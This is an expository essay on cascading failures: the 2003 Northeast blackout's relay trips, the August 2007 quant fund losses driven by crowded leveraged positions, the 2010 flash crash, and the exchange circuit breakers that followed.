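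Cleveland had automatic load shedding, but it responded to frequency instead of voltage. While the city was still connected to the eastern grid, its frequency stayed close to 60 Hz even as its voltage sank. The frequency dropped only after the links to the grid had broken, and the scheme disconnected about 1,750 MW of load between 4:10:39 and 4:10:50 p.m. A smaller cut less than five minutes earlier might have saved the whole region. The investigators' simulations suggest that a scheme triggered by low voltage might have acted by 4:09:06 p.m. and reduced the overloads that spread the failure.

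Before the Sammis–Star line tripped, the initial failures had cut off about 600 MW of demand, around 1% of the final total. The grid then amplified them into the full blackout, too quickly for operators to call one another.

### Generators that left too early

Generators have relays too, mainly to prevent damage to expensive turbines. About 84% of the units that shut down did so after the islands had formed, when each island needed all the power it could get. Load shedding in the Northeast was supposed to start at 59.3 Hz and finish before the frequency reached 57.5 Hz, where generators would disconnect to protect themselves. But many generators had trip settings that did not fit this plan. When a generator disconnects early, it creates a feedback loop by lowering the frequency further and bringing other generators closer to their own limits.

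The Task Force also found generators set to trip when voltage fell to 90% of normal or higher, although it saw no reason for a threshold above 80%. If generators had stayed connected longer during the disturbance, load shedding would have had more time to work. It is uncertain how much this would have helped, because the Task Force had no useful information about why 40% of the generators that shut down during or after the cascade did so. The same conflict between protecting a machine and supporting the grid arose later with small solar generators that shared a frequency threshold for disconnecting, and in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

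### Where the failure stopped

Power swings weaken with distance, and dense networks of high-voltage lines absorb them better. Both effects protected much of the area south and west of the blackout. Relays also helped contain the blackout by tripping two lines between Pennsylvania and New York early, which shielded most of Pennsylvania. Each line was more than 170 miles long, and a long line has a high impedance, so its relay has a wide reach. The Northeast's operators had also kept voltages higher that day to prepare for the late-afternoon peak, so they had more in reserve than Ohio.

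Inside the separated area, whether a region kept its power depended on the balance between its generation and demand. Most of New England, which had been exporting about 600 MW to New York, kept its power after losing that connection. New York City and its surroundings had relied on imports. Their utility, Consolidated Edison, automatically disconnected more than 40% of its load, but the frequency kept falling and the city lost power. Québec was almost entirely unaffected because its links to its neighbours use direct current, which does not pass on swings in frequency.

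An electrical island in western New York kept supplying about 5,700 MW of demand, mostly from the hydroelectric plants at Niagara Falls and on the St Lawrence River. Engineers used it as a base for restoring power to New York and Ontario. NERC reports that most customers had power again within hours, but some American areas waited two days and parts of Ontario had rotating blackouts for up to two weeks. The Task Force says the slowest American areas waited four days and Ontario's rotating blackouts lasted more than a week. It cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

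### Overload or common settings?

Overload explains more of the first half of the afternoon than the relays do. No zone 3 relay tripped any of the three lines that hit trees, and better tree trimming or earlier load shedding could have stopped the trouble at that point. The conclusions to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* list factors that the 2003 blackout shared with earlier ones in 1965 and 1996. These include trees, poor training and operators who could not see what was happening on their networks, but not relay settings.

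The case for common settings rests on the Task Force's finding that, starting at 4:05:57 p.m., zone 3 relays tripped the Sammis–Star line and then 13 more important lines in under five minutes. That count includes lines tripped by several zone 2 relays in Michigan, which reached as far as zone 3 relays but had no deliberate delay. All the relays worked as their owners had set them. The Task Force called them the "common mode of failure" that sped up the spread. But each trip also added load to the remaining lines and made the next trip more likely, so this was not a pure common-cause failure.

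Without these trips, the lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, as Dale–West Canton had. The Task Force thought the grid could have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for operators to recognise the danger and shed load, though they had already missed many warnings. The simulation offers firmer evidence that relay settings gave the cascade much of its speed and reach, although overload started it. The main links from eastern Michigan to the west and north were not overloaded in the simulation when relays tripped them.

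Relay trips had also caused a large blackout in 1965. A backup relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines from a power station because the load had passed the relay's 375 MW setting, which the operators did not know about. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds, and 30 million people lost power.

All the relays needed to tolerate more load. Varying their settings would not have been a good remedy, because a relay that trips before the others shifts its line's load onto the other lines sooner. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. After the blackout, the company that maintained some of the Michigan relays reduced their setting from 88 to 55 ohms. With the same simplification as before, this raises the current needed to trip a 345-kilovolt line at normal voltage from about 2,260 to 3,620 amperes.

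The Task Force's main recommendation was to make reliability standards compulsory, with penalties for breaking them. Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout* reports that NERC's successor became the official reliability organisation in July 2006 and that compliance became mandatory in June 2007. Federal regulators approved a standard on relay loading, PRC-023, in 2010. Its main criterion requires relays on large lines to tolerate 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, even when voltage has fallen to 85% of normal. If the line in the earlier example had a rating of 1,500 amperes, it would have to stay connected at 2,250 amperes and 170,000 volts. The ratio of that voltage to that current is about 76 ohms, so the line's zone 3 setting of 100 ohms would break the rule.

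## The losses of quantitative funds in August 2007

Most of the hedge funds that lost heavily in the week of 6 August 2007 were quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models. Some of the most consistently profitable funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far, although the S&P 500 ended the week about 1.5% higher. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and they rarely reveal what they own, so nobody could look up their holdings the way investigators of the 2003 blackout could look up the relay settings on the failed lines.

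### Market-neutral funds and their borrowing

The worst-hit funds were market-neutral. Such a fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. If a fund has $100 million on each side and the whole market drops 3%, it loses $3 million on the shares it owns and gains $3 million on the ones it sold short. It profits only when the shares it owns do better than the ones it sold short.

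The difference is usually small, so funds enlarge it with leverage, which means holding positions larger than their own capital. A fund with $25 million of capital, $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales has leverage of 8 to 1, because its positions total $200 million. If the stocks it bought return 2 percentage points more than the stocks it sold short, it earns $2 million, or 8% of its capital. The fund's broker lends the money and shares, and holds the positions as collateral. When losses reduce the fund's capital, the broker can make a margin call, which is a demand for more cash. A fund that cannot pay must close positions or let the broker close them. Cryptocurrency exchanges later automated these forced closures.

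### How rival firms came to hold the same shares

The funds guarded their models as trade secrets, yet many of the models picked similar shares. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) gives several reasons. Analysts at different firms tested their ideas on the same historical data and so found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform expensive ones. Many firms built their portfolios with risk software from the same few suppliers. A newer type of fund, which sells short up to 30% of its value, used much the same methods and had attracted about $75 billion.

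Traders call positions crowded when too much money follows one strategy relative to the profit it offers. This can happen whether or not the strategy makes sense. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one fund needs cash and closes its positions quickly, it sells odd-numbered shares and buys back even-numbered ones. The other funds then lose money, as does a fund that owns mostly odd-numbered shares for unrelated reasons.

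### A simulated fund as a detector

Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's books. They simulated a simple strategy on about 3,600 American shares instead, and looked for signs of other people's trading in its results. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With $N$ shares, its position in share $i$ on day $t$ is

$$w_{i,t}=-\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1}-R_{m,t-1}\right),$$

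where $R_{i,t-1}$ is the share's return on the previous day and $R_{m,t-1}$ is the average return of all the shares. A share that beat the average by 4% gets a short position twice as large as one that beat it by 2%. The purchases and short sales always balance.

The strategy makes money when the previous day's price movements reverse, as they usually do slightly. A burst of selling pushes a price a little too low, and whoever buys then earns a small profit when it recovers. But a large fund that takes days to close its positions pushes the same shares in the same direction each day, so the movements continue and the strategy loses money. A run of heavy losses can therefore reveal a large sale even when nobody can see the seller.

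The simulation leaves out trading costs, so its profits are unrealistically high, but their decline is still informative. The average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, as investors put more money into the same opportunities. A fund that used 2 to 1 leverage in 1998 would have needed almost 8 to 1 in 2006 to earn the same return. Khandani and Lo therefore calculated the returns for August 2007 at both levels.

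| Date | Strategy at 2 to 1 (no extra leverage) | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With leverage of 8 to 1, the simulated fund lost a little over a quarter of its capital in three days. The press reported losses of a similar size at real funds. One Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% that week.

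Share indices rose on both 7 and 8 August, and bonds and currencies barely moved, so a general fall in the market cannot explain the funds' losses on those days. The S&P 500's drop on 9 August is harder to interpret. Khandani and Lo attribute part of it to ordinary funds cutting their risks by then, but bad news about mortgages also reached the market that day.

On Friday 10 August, the strategy won back most of what it had lost. A fund that kept its leverage at 8 to 1 all week would have lost about 5.5% over the week. If it had halved its leverage on Thursday night, it would have lost almost 15%. Cutting risk after three days of heavy losses was prudent for each fund, but it kept the fund from recovering most of those losses on Friday.

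### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis links the funds' losses to American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to risky borrowers. Losses on these mortgages had mounted during July, and firms finished valuing their July positions around early August. A firm that owned both mortgages and a quantitative share portfolio may then have needed cash or wanted less risk, and sold the shares because they were the easiest to sell. Its trades would have moved prices against every fund with similar positions. As those funds reduced their own positions, they would have moved prices further.

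The rebound is good evidence for this explanation. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, prices should have stayed at Thursday's levels. The CFTC had applied the same test to the 1987 crash and found that prices stayed low. The pattern by company size also fits. Between 7 and 9 August, the strategy without extra leverage lost 9.3% in the fourth-smallest tenth of companies, but only 3.5% in the largest tenth, and gained 2.5% in the smallest. Large quantitative funds probably traded mid-sized companies most, because small companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and the biggest companies' shares offered little profit.

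### How leverage turns a loss into a sale

A fund that wants to keep its leverage constant must shrink its positions after a loss. If the fund with $25 million of capital and $100 million on each side loses 2% on each side, the shares it owns fall to $98 million and the shares it has to buy back rise to $102 million. It has lost $4 million, or 16% of its capital, and has $21 million left. Its positions still total $200 million, so its leverage has risen to 9.5 to 1. At 8 to 1 it can hold only $168 million, so it must close $32 million of positions by selling $14 million of the shares it owns and buying back $18 million of those it sold short.

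A market-neutral fund with leverage $L$ that loses a fraction $x$ on its positions must close a fraction $Lx$ of them. A 2% loss forces it to close 16% of its positions at 8-to-1 leverage, but only 8% at 4 to 1.

The feedback loop appears when many funds hold the same positions. If closing 16% of those positions moves prices against the funds by another 1%, half the original movement, then $g$ is 0.5 and the first 2% loss grows to about 4%. With leverage of 4 to 1 and the same shares and rules, $g$ would be 0.25 and the loss would stop at about 2.7%.

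Lenders can make the loop stronger. If the broker responds to the price swings by lowering the limit from 8 to 6, the fund can hold only $126 million and must close $74 million instead of $32 million. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen call this kind of process a liquidity spiral, in which falling prices make borrowing harder, which pushes prices down further. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo 2008), a sequel to an earlier paper with the same title, cites Brunnermeier's argument that relatively small shocks can start such a spiral.

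The funds' risk models did not allow for this. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which would have been practically impossible if the models had measured normal price swings correctly. The models' risk estimates were based on years in which no large fund had closed such positions in a hurry. On ordinary days, the funds reduced price swings by buying stocks that had fallen and selling those that had risen. This made the strategy look safer than it was, and managers used the low risk estimates to justify more leverage.

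### Dating the selling from individual trades

For the second paper, Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades in 1,500 American companies between July and September. They simulated a new strategy that, every five minutes, bought the tenth of shares that had fallen most in the previous five minutes and sold short the tenth that had risen most. The strategy imitates a market maker, who buys when others want to sell and sells when they want to buy. They also simulated five portfolios based on well-known measures of a share's appeal, such as the value of a company's assets relative to its share price.

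Two bursts of selling stood out. On 1 August, portfolios built on two of the five measures suddenly lost value from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., while those built on the other three gained a little. The second burst, strongest among financial companies' shares, lasted from the market's opening on 6 August until about 1 p.m. The five-minute strategy ended that day with its first daily loss since the data began in July. The daily strategy had shown a gain for 6 August, so the first paper dated the trouble to the 7th.

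Portfolios of cheap shares had been losing value since early July. In early August, the five measures accounted for more than 10% of the differences in how heavily investors traded each share, compared with never more than 5% before July. This increase would happen if funds that used such measures were closing their positions.

The worst losses came on 8 August, when the five-minute strategy lost an average of 0.19% on each set of trades, compared with 0.01% the day before. The signs of selling by quantitative funds were no stronger than earlier in the week, except in one measure, which tracks shares that have recently risen. Khandani and Lo infer that some of the buyers had left. By 2007, hedge funds with fast trading programs did much of the market makers' work, but unlike the specialists on the New York Stock Exchange, they had no duty to keep trading and could stop after losing money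 on the 6th and 7th. A fund that took their place using the daily version of the strategy would have earned 8.2%, without extra leverage, on positions opened on 8 August and held for five days.

Khandani and Lo estimated how far a trade of a given size moved the price, which should rise when market makers leave. This measure had been climbing since late July, but the sudden jump they cite came on 10 August, two days after market makers supposedly left, which makes it awkward evidence for that departure.

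### What the simulations cannot show

Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect. They cannot say who sold first, or whether a margin call forced the sale. Several managers may have independently decided to reduce their leverage in early August, without realising how many others held the same positions. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo suggested that some people in the industry already knew who had sold first and why. In the second, they doubted that even the firms involved fully understood what had happened.

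Simulated returns also can't distinguish a first seller from those who followed. One very large fund selling for four days would produce much the same returns as ten funds reacting to each other, so nobody can calculate $g$ for this episode. The evidence that funds held similar positions is stronger than the evidence for a spiral. Many separate firms lost money in the same few days while the market rose, which is hard to explain unless their positions overlapped.

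It is also unclear how much of the decision-making was automated. Computers chose the shares and placed the orders, but managers, risk committees and brokers could all require a fund to reduce its positions. The worst losses lasted three days, so people had at least two nights to consider what to do. If people made the main decisions, the episode resembles portfolio insurance in 1987 more than the relay trips of 2003, and the rule the funds shared was to cut positions after a loss.

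Recovery was quick because the shares traded openly all day, and new buyers could see that prices had moved too far. Khandani and Lo suspected that losses would have been larger in assets without such public prices. But with constant pricing, a brief dip can trigger a margin call that would not occur if the assets were valued monthly. Khandani and Lo proposed an American agency to investigate financial failures, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. They did not expect funds to agree to limit leverage, because each would gain by borrowing more while its rivals held back.

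### Similar losses in 2025 and 2026

The nearest recent parallel is the summer of 2025. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quantitative share funds lost 4.2% between June and late July, while American shares rose about 8%. Managers who pick shares by their own judgement avoided similar losses. According to Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025), Goldman said the funds lost money while trying to exit crowded trades, especially short sales. A fall in MSCI's measures of crowding fits that explanation, but MSCI, like Khandani and Lo, had no access to the funds' holdings.

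The pace was very different from 2007. Losses built up steadily over 38 trading days, and funds recovered only about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). Crowded positions could plausibly explain the losses, but there was no sudden collapse that would take a liquidity spiral to explain.

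In 2026 the crowding extended well beyond quantitative funds. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) cites Goldman figures showing that stock-picking, quantitative and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8% on the same day three times in 2026, most recently on 15 October. This had not happened between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. An index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48% that month, against 0.87% for the S&P 500, as investors abandoned crowded positions in AI companies, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. Hedge funds also cut their leverage at the fastest pace since March, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*.

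A shared bet on AI companies explains the hedge fund losses of 2026 better than shared algorithms do, because managers who picked shares by judgement had made the same bet. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) reports that two quantitative firms, D. E. Shaw and Quantedge, made money in October. It also reports that the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% in a single day in early November, whereas the first heavy losses of August 2007 came while the indices were rising. The falling prices, crowded positions and shrinking leverage of 2026 do resemble what the unwind hypothesis describes.

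## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Khandani and Lo suspected that fast trading programs had left the market when it came under strain in August 2007. On Thursday 6 May 2010, many such programs left within minutes. American share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day when they fell another 5–6% shortly after 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, then rebounded almost as quickly. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348. Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* put the value that briefly disappeared at $1 trillion.

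SEC and CFTC staff investigated the crash together. Their summary, in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traces the fall to one fund's order to sell $4.1 billion of futures, less than half a percent of the trillion dollars in market value lost. Nearly all of the sudden drop was amplification, because news about companies cannot explain a fall that reversed within half an hour. Traders and researchers have argued since then about how much of the drop to blame on the fund.

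### A sale paced by volume

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. By then, orders waiting to buy E-minis, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. Each E-mini was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the group, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. It could instead have paid a dealer to take the whole block or had its staff enter the orders by hand.

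A program following a rule of this kind can cause itself to sell faster. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next minute. If the buyers keep them, volume rises to 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the minute after that. If the buyers are instead fast traders who pass the contracts around until each has changed hands ten times, the 900 contracts add 9,000 to volume. Volume reaches 19,000, and the program sells 1,710 contracts, then 2,439 a minute later. Its sales rise with volume as if the market could absorb more, although no additional investor wants to own the contracts.

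This is a feedback loop in the speed of selling, with $g$ equal to 0.09 times the number of times each contract changes hands. If each contract changes hands ten times, $g$ is 0.9 and the pace levels off at 9,000 contracts a minute, ten times its starting level. If each changes hands twelve times, $g$ is above 1 and the pace keeps rising until the program has nothing left to sell.

Over the previous three days, traders had traded an average of about 99 E-minis a second. At that rate, the program would have needed about 2 hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts, but on 6 May it took 20 minutes. The same fund group had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using hand-entered orders and programs that also took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell.

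### The fall in the futures market

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use programs to trade many times a minute and try to keep their holdings small. By 2:41 p.m. they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they were usually willing to hold. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The fund's program responded to the growing volume by selling faster, and the E-mini fell about 3%.

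As in 1987, arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap futures and selling shares. They also sold SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, and SPY fell about 3% in the same four minutes.

The high-frequency traders then ran short of other buyers. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m. they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators called this "hot-potato" trading because the firms quickly passed the same contracts back and forth. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argued that this trading sped up the fund's selling and probably increased its effect on the price.

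In those 15 seconds the E-mini fell another 1.7%, to its low of 1,056. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the morning's level. The fund's program had been selling about 2,700 contracts a minute on average, so it could have used them all up in less than 25 seconds.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to break feedback loops among stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. It halts trading when carrying out these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%.

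During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but nobody could buy or sell. The exchange then reopened, as it does each morning, with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 p.m. and soon began to rise. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The halt lasted only five seconds, but that is a long time for a trading program. It interrupted the hot-potato trading and let buy orders accumulate, so sellers no longer had to accept the few bids available at that instant. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and interest in buying increased during the pause.

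Prices began to recover while the fund was still selling. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51 p.m., more than twice as fast as before. This is good evidence that the market could absorb the fund's order once other buyers had returned, but weaker evidence that the halt brought them back, because the contracts also looked cheap after falling more than 5%.

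### The collapse of individual shares

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures market began to recover. Market makers and other firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved beyond set limits. The fall in the index triggered many of these pauses at about 2:45 p.m., and staff then had to decide whether it was safe to resume.

They had good reasons to wait. The prices might have been errors in the data, and some firms feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. They also worried that exchanges would cancel trades at extreme prices. Suppose a share falls from $40 to $10 in a few minutes, and a firm buys it at $10 and sells it at $38. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it does not own and may have to buy one at $40.

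Some firms offered worse prices or traded smaller amounts, and many withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Dealers who usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead, where they added to the selling when few buyers remained. Falling prices also set off small investors' stop orders.

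In some shares the only bids left were stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that nobody expects to be used. Market makers who had to quote a price at all times could meet this duty with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent. An order to sell "at the market" takes the best available bid, so once the real bids were gone, some investors sold for a penny a share. Others, whose orders were to buy at any price, paid as much as $100,000 a share.

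Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., investors traded about 2 billion shares, more than 98% of them within 10% of the 2:40 p.m. price. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from it. The exchanges cancelled all of those trades that evening but let less extreme ones stand, including sales at 50% below the 2:40 p.m. price.

The regulators found that each firm that withdrew had its own rule for pausing trading, based on its own combination of signals, but the fall was sharp enough to trigger many of these rules at once. Each pause protected the firm that used it, and one firm's absence alone would hardly have mattered.

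### What the audit trail shows

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They could see directly who bought and who sold, which Khandani and Lo could not do for 2007. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour, because traders in this market have no official titles.

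| Class | How the study defined it | Trading between 2:32 p.m. and the halt |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active accounts that traded all day but held little | Bought about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 |
| Market makers | Less active accounts with the same habits | Bought up to 1,500 and kept them |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of the account's own volume that day | Sold more than 80,000 on balance |
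| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of the account's own volume | Bought about 50,000 on balance |
| Opportunistic traders | Other accounts that traded ten or more contracts | Took up most of the difference |
| Small traders | Fewer than ten contracts | Under 1% of volume |

Kirilenko and colleagues identified high-frequency traders and market makers by their trading on the three earlier days, so a firm that behaved unusually on 6 May stayed in its class. Together the two classes never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days. Sellers had about 30,000 more contracts to sell than fundamental buyers wanted, five times that maximum. Opportunistic traders could take most of the remaining contracts, probably because many were arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time, moving the selling pressure into the stock market.

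The study then tested whether the firms changed their habits during the fall. For each class it estimated

$$\Delta y_t=\alpha+\varphi\,\Delta y_{t-1}+\delta\,y_{t-1}+\sum_{i=0}^{20}\beta_i\,\Delta p_{t-i}+\varepsilon_t .$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of contracts the class holds in second $t$, $\Delta y_t$ is the change in that number from the second before, and $\Delta p_t$ is the change in price. A negative $\delta$ means the class trades its holdings back towards zero. The $\beta_i$ measure how its trading relates to price changes in the same second and the 20 seconds before. The constant $\alpha$ allows for steady drift, $\varphi$ is the coefficient on the previous second's trading, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unexplained remainder.

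On the three ordinary days, $\delta$ was negative for both classes. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell when it fell, while market makers did the opposite. During the fall on 6 May, the market makers' pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not. However, the test covers more than 13 minutes, so it could miss a change that lasted only for the worst 15 seconds.

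High-frequency traders were also quick to sell before the best bid fell. On ordinary days, they made about 34% of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting bid. Their share of these sales rose to 55% just before the best bid fell and dropped to 15% just after. They behaved similarly on 6 May.

In an earlier version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The final version, published in 2017, makes no claim about cause, because prices and holdings affect each other. The two versions are compatible. A firm that always sells its contracts within a minute or so does little harm when there are willing buyers, but it adds to the selling pressure when there are none.

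### Objections to blaming the fund

Waddell & Reed said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading E-minis that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested the regulators' conclusion (Fortune, 2016). In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) argued that "there was no one culprit", because buyers were already hard to find before the sale.

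In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex distributed market data, blamed a trader who had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds. He said the sale went through all ten visible levels of buy orders and caused a burst of new prices that overwhelmed other firms' computers. The regulators found that doubts about data influenced traders, but they did not consider delays the primary cause. In Hunsader's account, this trader did the most damage, but the fund was still part of the chain of events because it had sold the contracts that the trader resold.

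Nanex also argued that the fund's program never pushed the price down by accepting a lower bid, because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. But a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which accept the best bid available.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a lone trader in London, at the request of the American authorities. Sarao had practised spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. Large false sell orders make it look as if the price is about to drop. Many firms' programs track the balance between buy and sell orders, so one person's false orders could influence them all in the same direction.

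According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Sarao's main program placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the best asking price and moved them whenever the market moved. On 6 May he ran it continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. The orders grew to 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million, and made up 20–29% of all sell orders during the last two hours. When he cancelled them, they were almost as large as all the buy orders in the market combined.

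Sarao admitted that his orders contributed to an extreme imbalance that day. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and CFTC (2016) announced a proposed settlement with more than $38 million in penalties. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in catching other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

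Sarao is unlikely to have been the main cause. He switched off the program a minute before the steepest fall began, although he kept placing smaller false orders until about 2:45 p.m. He also used the program more than 3,600 times over the years without another crash. On 5 May, for example, he ran it for about an hour with orders for 2,500 contracts and added more than 100 other false orders. He probably helped to scare off buyers before the fund's sale, but he settled the case, so no trial tested how much difference this made.

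### One large order or many similar traders?

The fund's order was large enough to account for the shortage of buyers in the futures market. The fund sold 35,000 contracts before the halt, while fundamental sellers as a group sold 30,000 more than fundamental buyers bought. If every other investor had acted the same way without the fund, purchases would have exceeded sales by about 5,000 contracts. That assumption probably overstates the buying, since some investors bought only because the price was falling. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the order, but researchers have since simulated crashes of about this size with AI agents as the traders.

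The limit on how many contracts the high-frequency traders could hold mattered more than their similarity. Sixteen very different programs with the same combined limit of about 4,000 contracts would also have needed other buyers for nearly everything the fund sold. But the actual traders all wanted to sell within moments of buying, so they could only pass contracts to each other, which raised the trading volume that the fund's program was following. If the fund's program had included a price limit, it would have stopped selling as the price fell, however similar the other traders were.

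Similar reactions explain more of the collapse in individual shares than of the fall in futures. The fund sold no shares, and the worst trades came after futures had begun to recover. The damage came from many firms withdrawing at the same moment, each for sensible reasons. A price limit on the fund's program would have helped only by preventing the first fall. In June, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for individual shares, so that all exchanges would stop trading a share together.

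## Trading pauses and their side effects since 1988

American exchanges had used pauses for the whole market since 1988, and in June 2010 they introduced five-minute pauses for single shares. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms had proposed market-wide pauses after the 1987 crash, arguing that a pause gives firms time to settle accounts and check that everyone can pay. Exchanges can also use the time to publicise how many sell orders are waiting, which may attract buyers. Large investors who know that trading can be paused have reason to avoid strategies, such as portfolio insurance, that assume they can sell huge amounts quickly.

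The task force acknowledged that a pause could trap investors who wanted to sell. But it pointed out that trading stops anyway in a violent fall, as it had in October 1987, and argued that a planned pause would do less harm than a haphazard one.

### Finding the right threshold

The original rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. In 1988, those falls were about 12% and 19% of the index, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and large trading firms. The exchanges later raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points and shortened the pauses, but the Dow rose faster than the triggers did. When the rule first stopped trading, on 27 October 1997, 350 points was only 4.5% of the index.

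The Dow took about five hours to lose those 350 points. When trading resumed after half an hour, it lost another 200 in 24 minutes, which triggered a close for the day. SEC staff later found little sign of a shortage of buyers before the first pause. The prevailing view was that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

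In 1998 the exchanges began setting the triggers as percentages, with the lowest at 10%. That was too high to stop the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. The current rules date from 2012 and use the S&P 500. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops all trading in shares and options for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute pauses do not apply from 3:25 p.m. A crash can still be too small to reach a fixed trigger, as happened in some later simulations with AI traders.

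### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

Starting in April 2013, exchanges replaced the 2010 pauses for individual shares with Limit Up-Limit Down, which is meant to keep trading going when buyers or sellers are missing only briefly. It limits trades to a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. When the share price is above $3, the band extends 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others.

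The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with an average price of $25. Nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25, so investors can no longer sell for a penny, as some did in 2010. If the lowest price any seller is asking drops to $23.75, a 15-second test begins. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel their orders. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then restarts it with an auction. In 2025 there were 97,195 of these tests and 10,763 pauses, about one pause for every nine tests.

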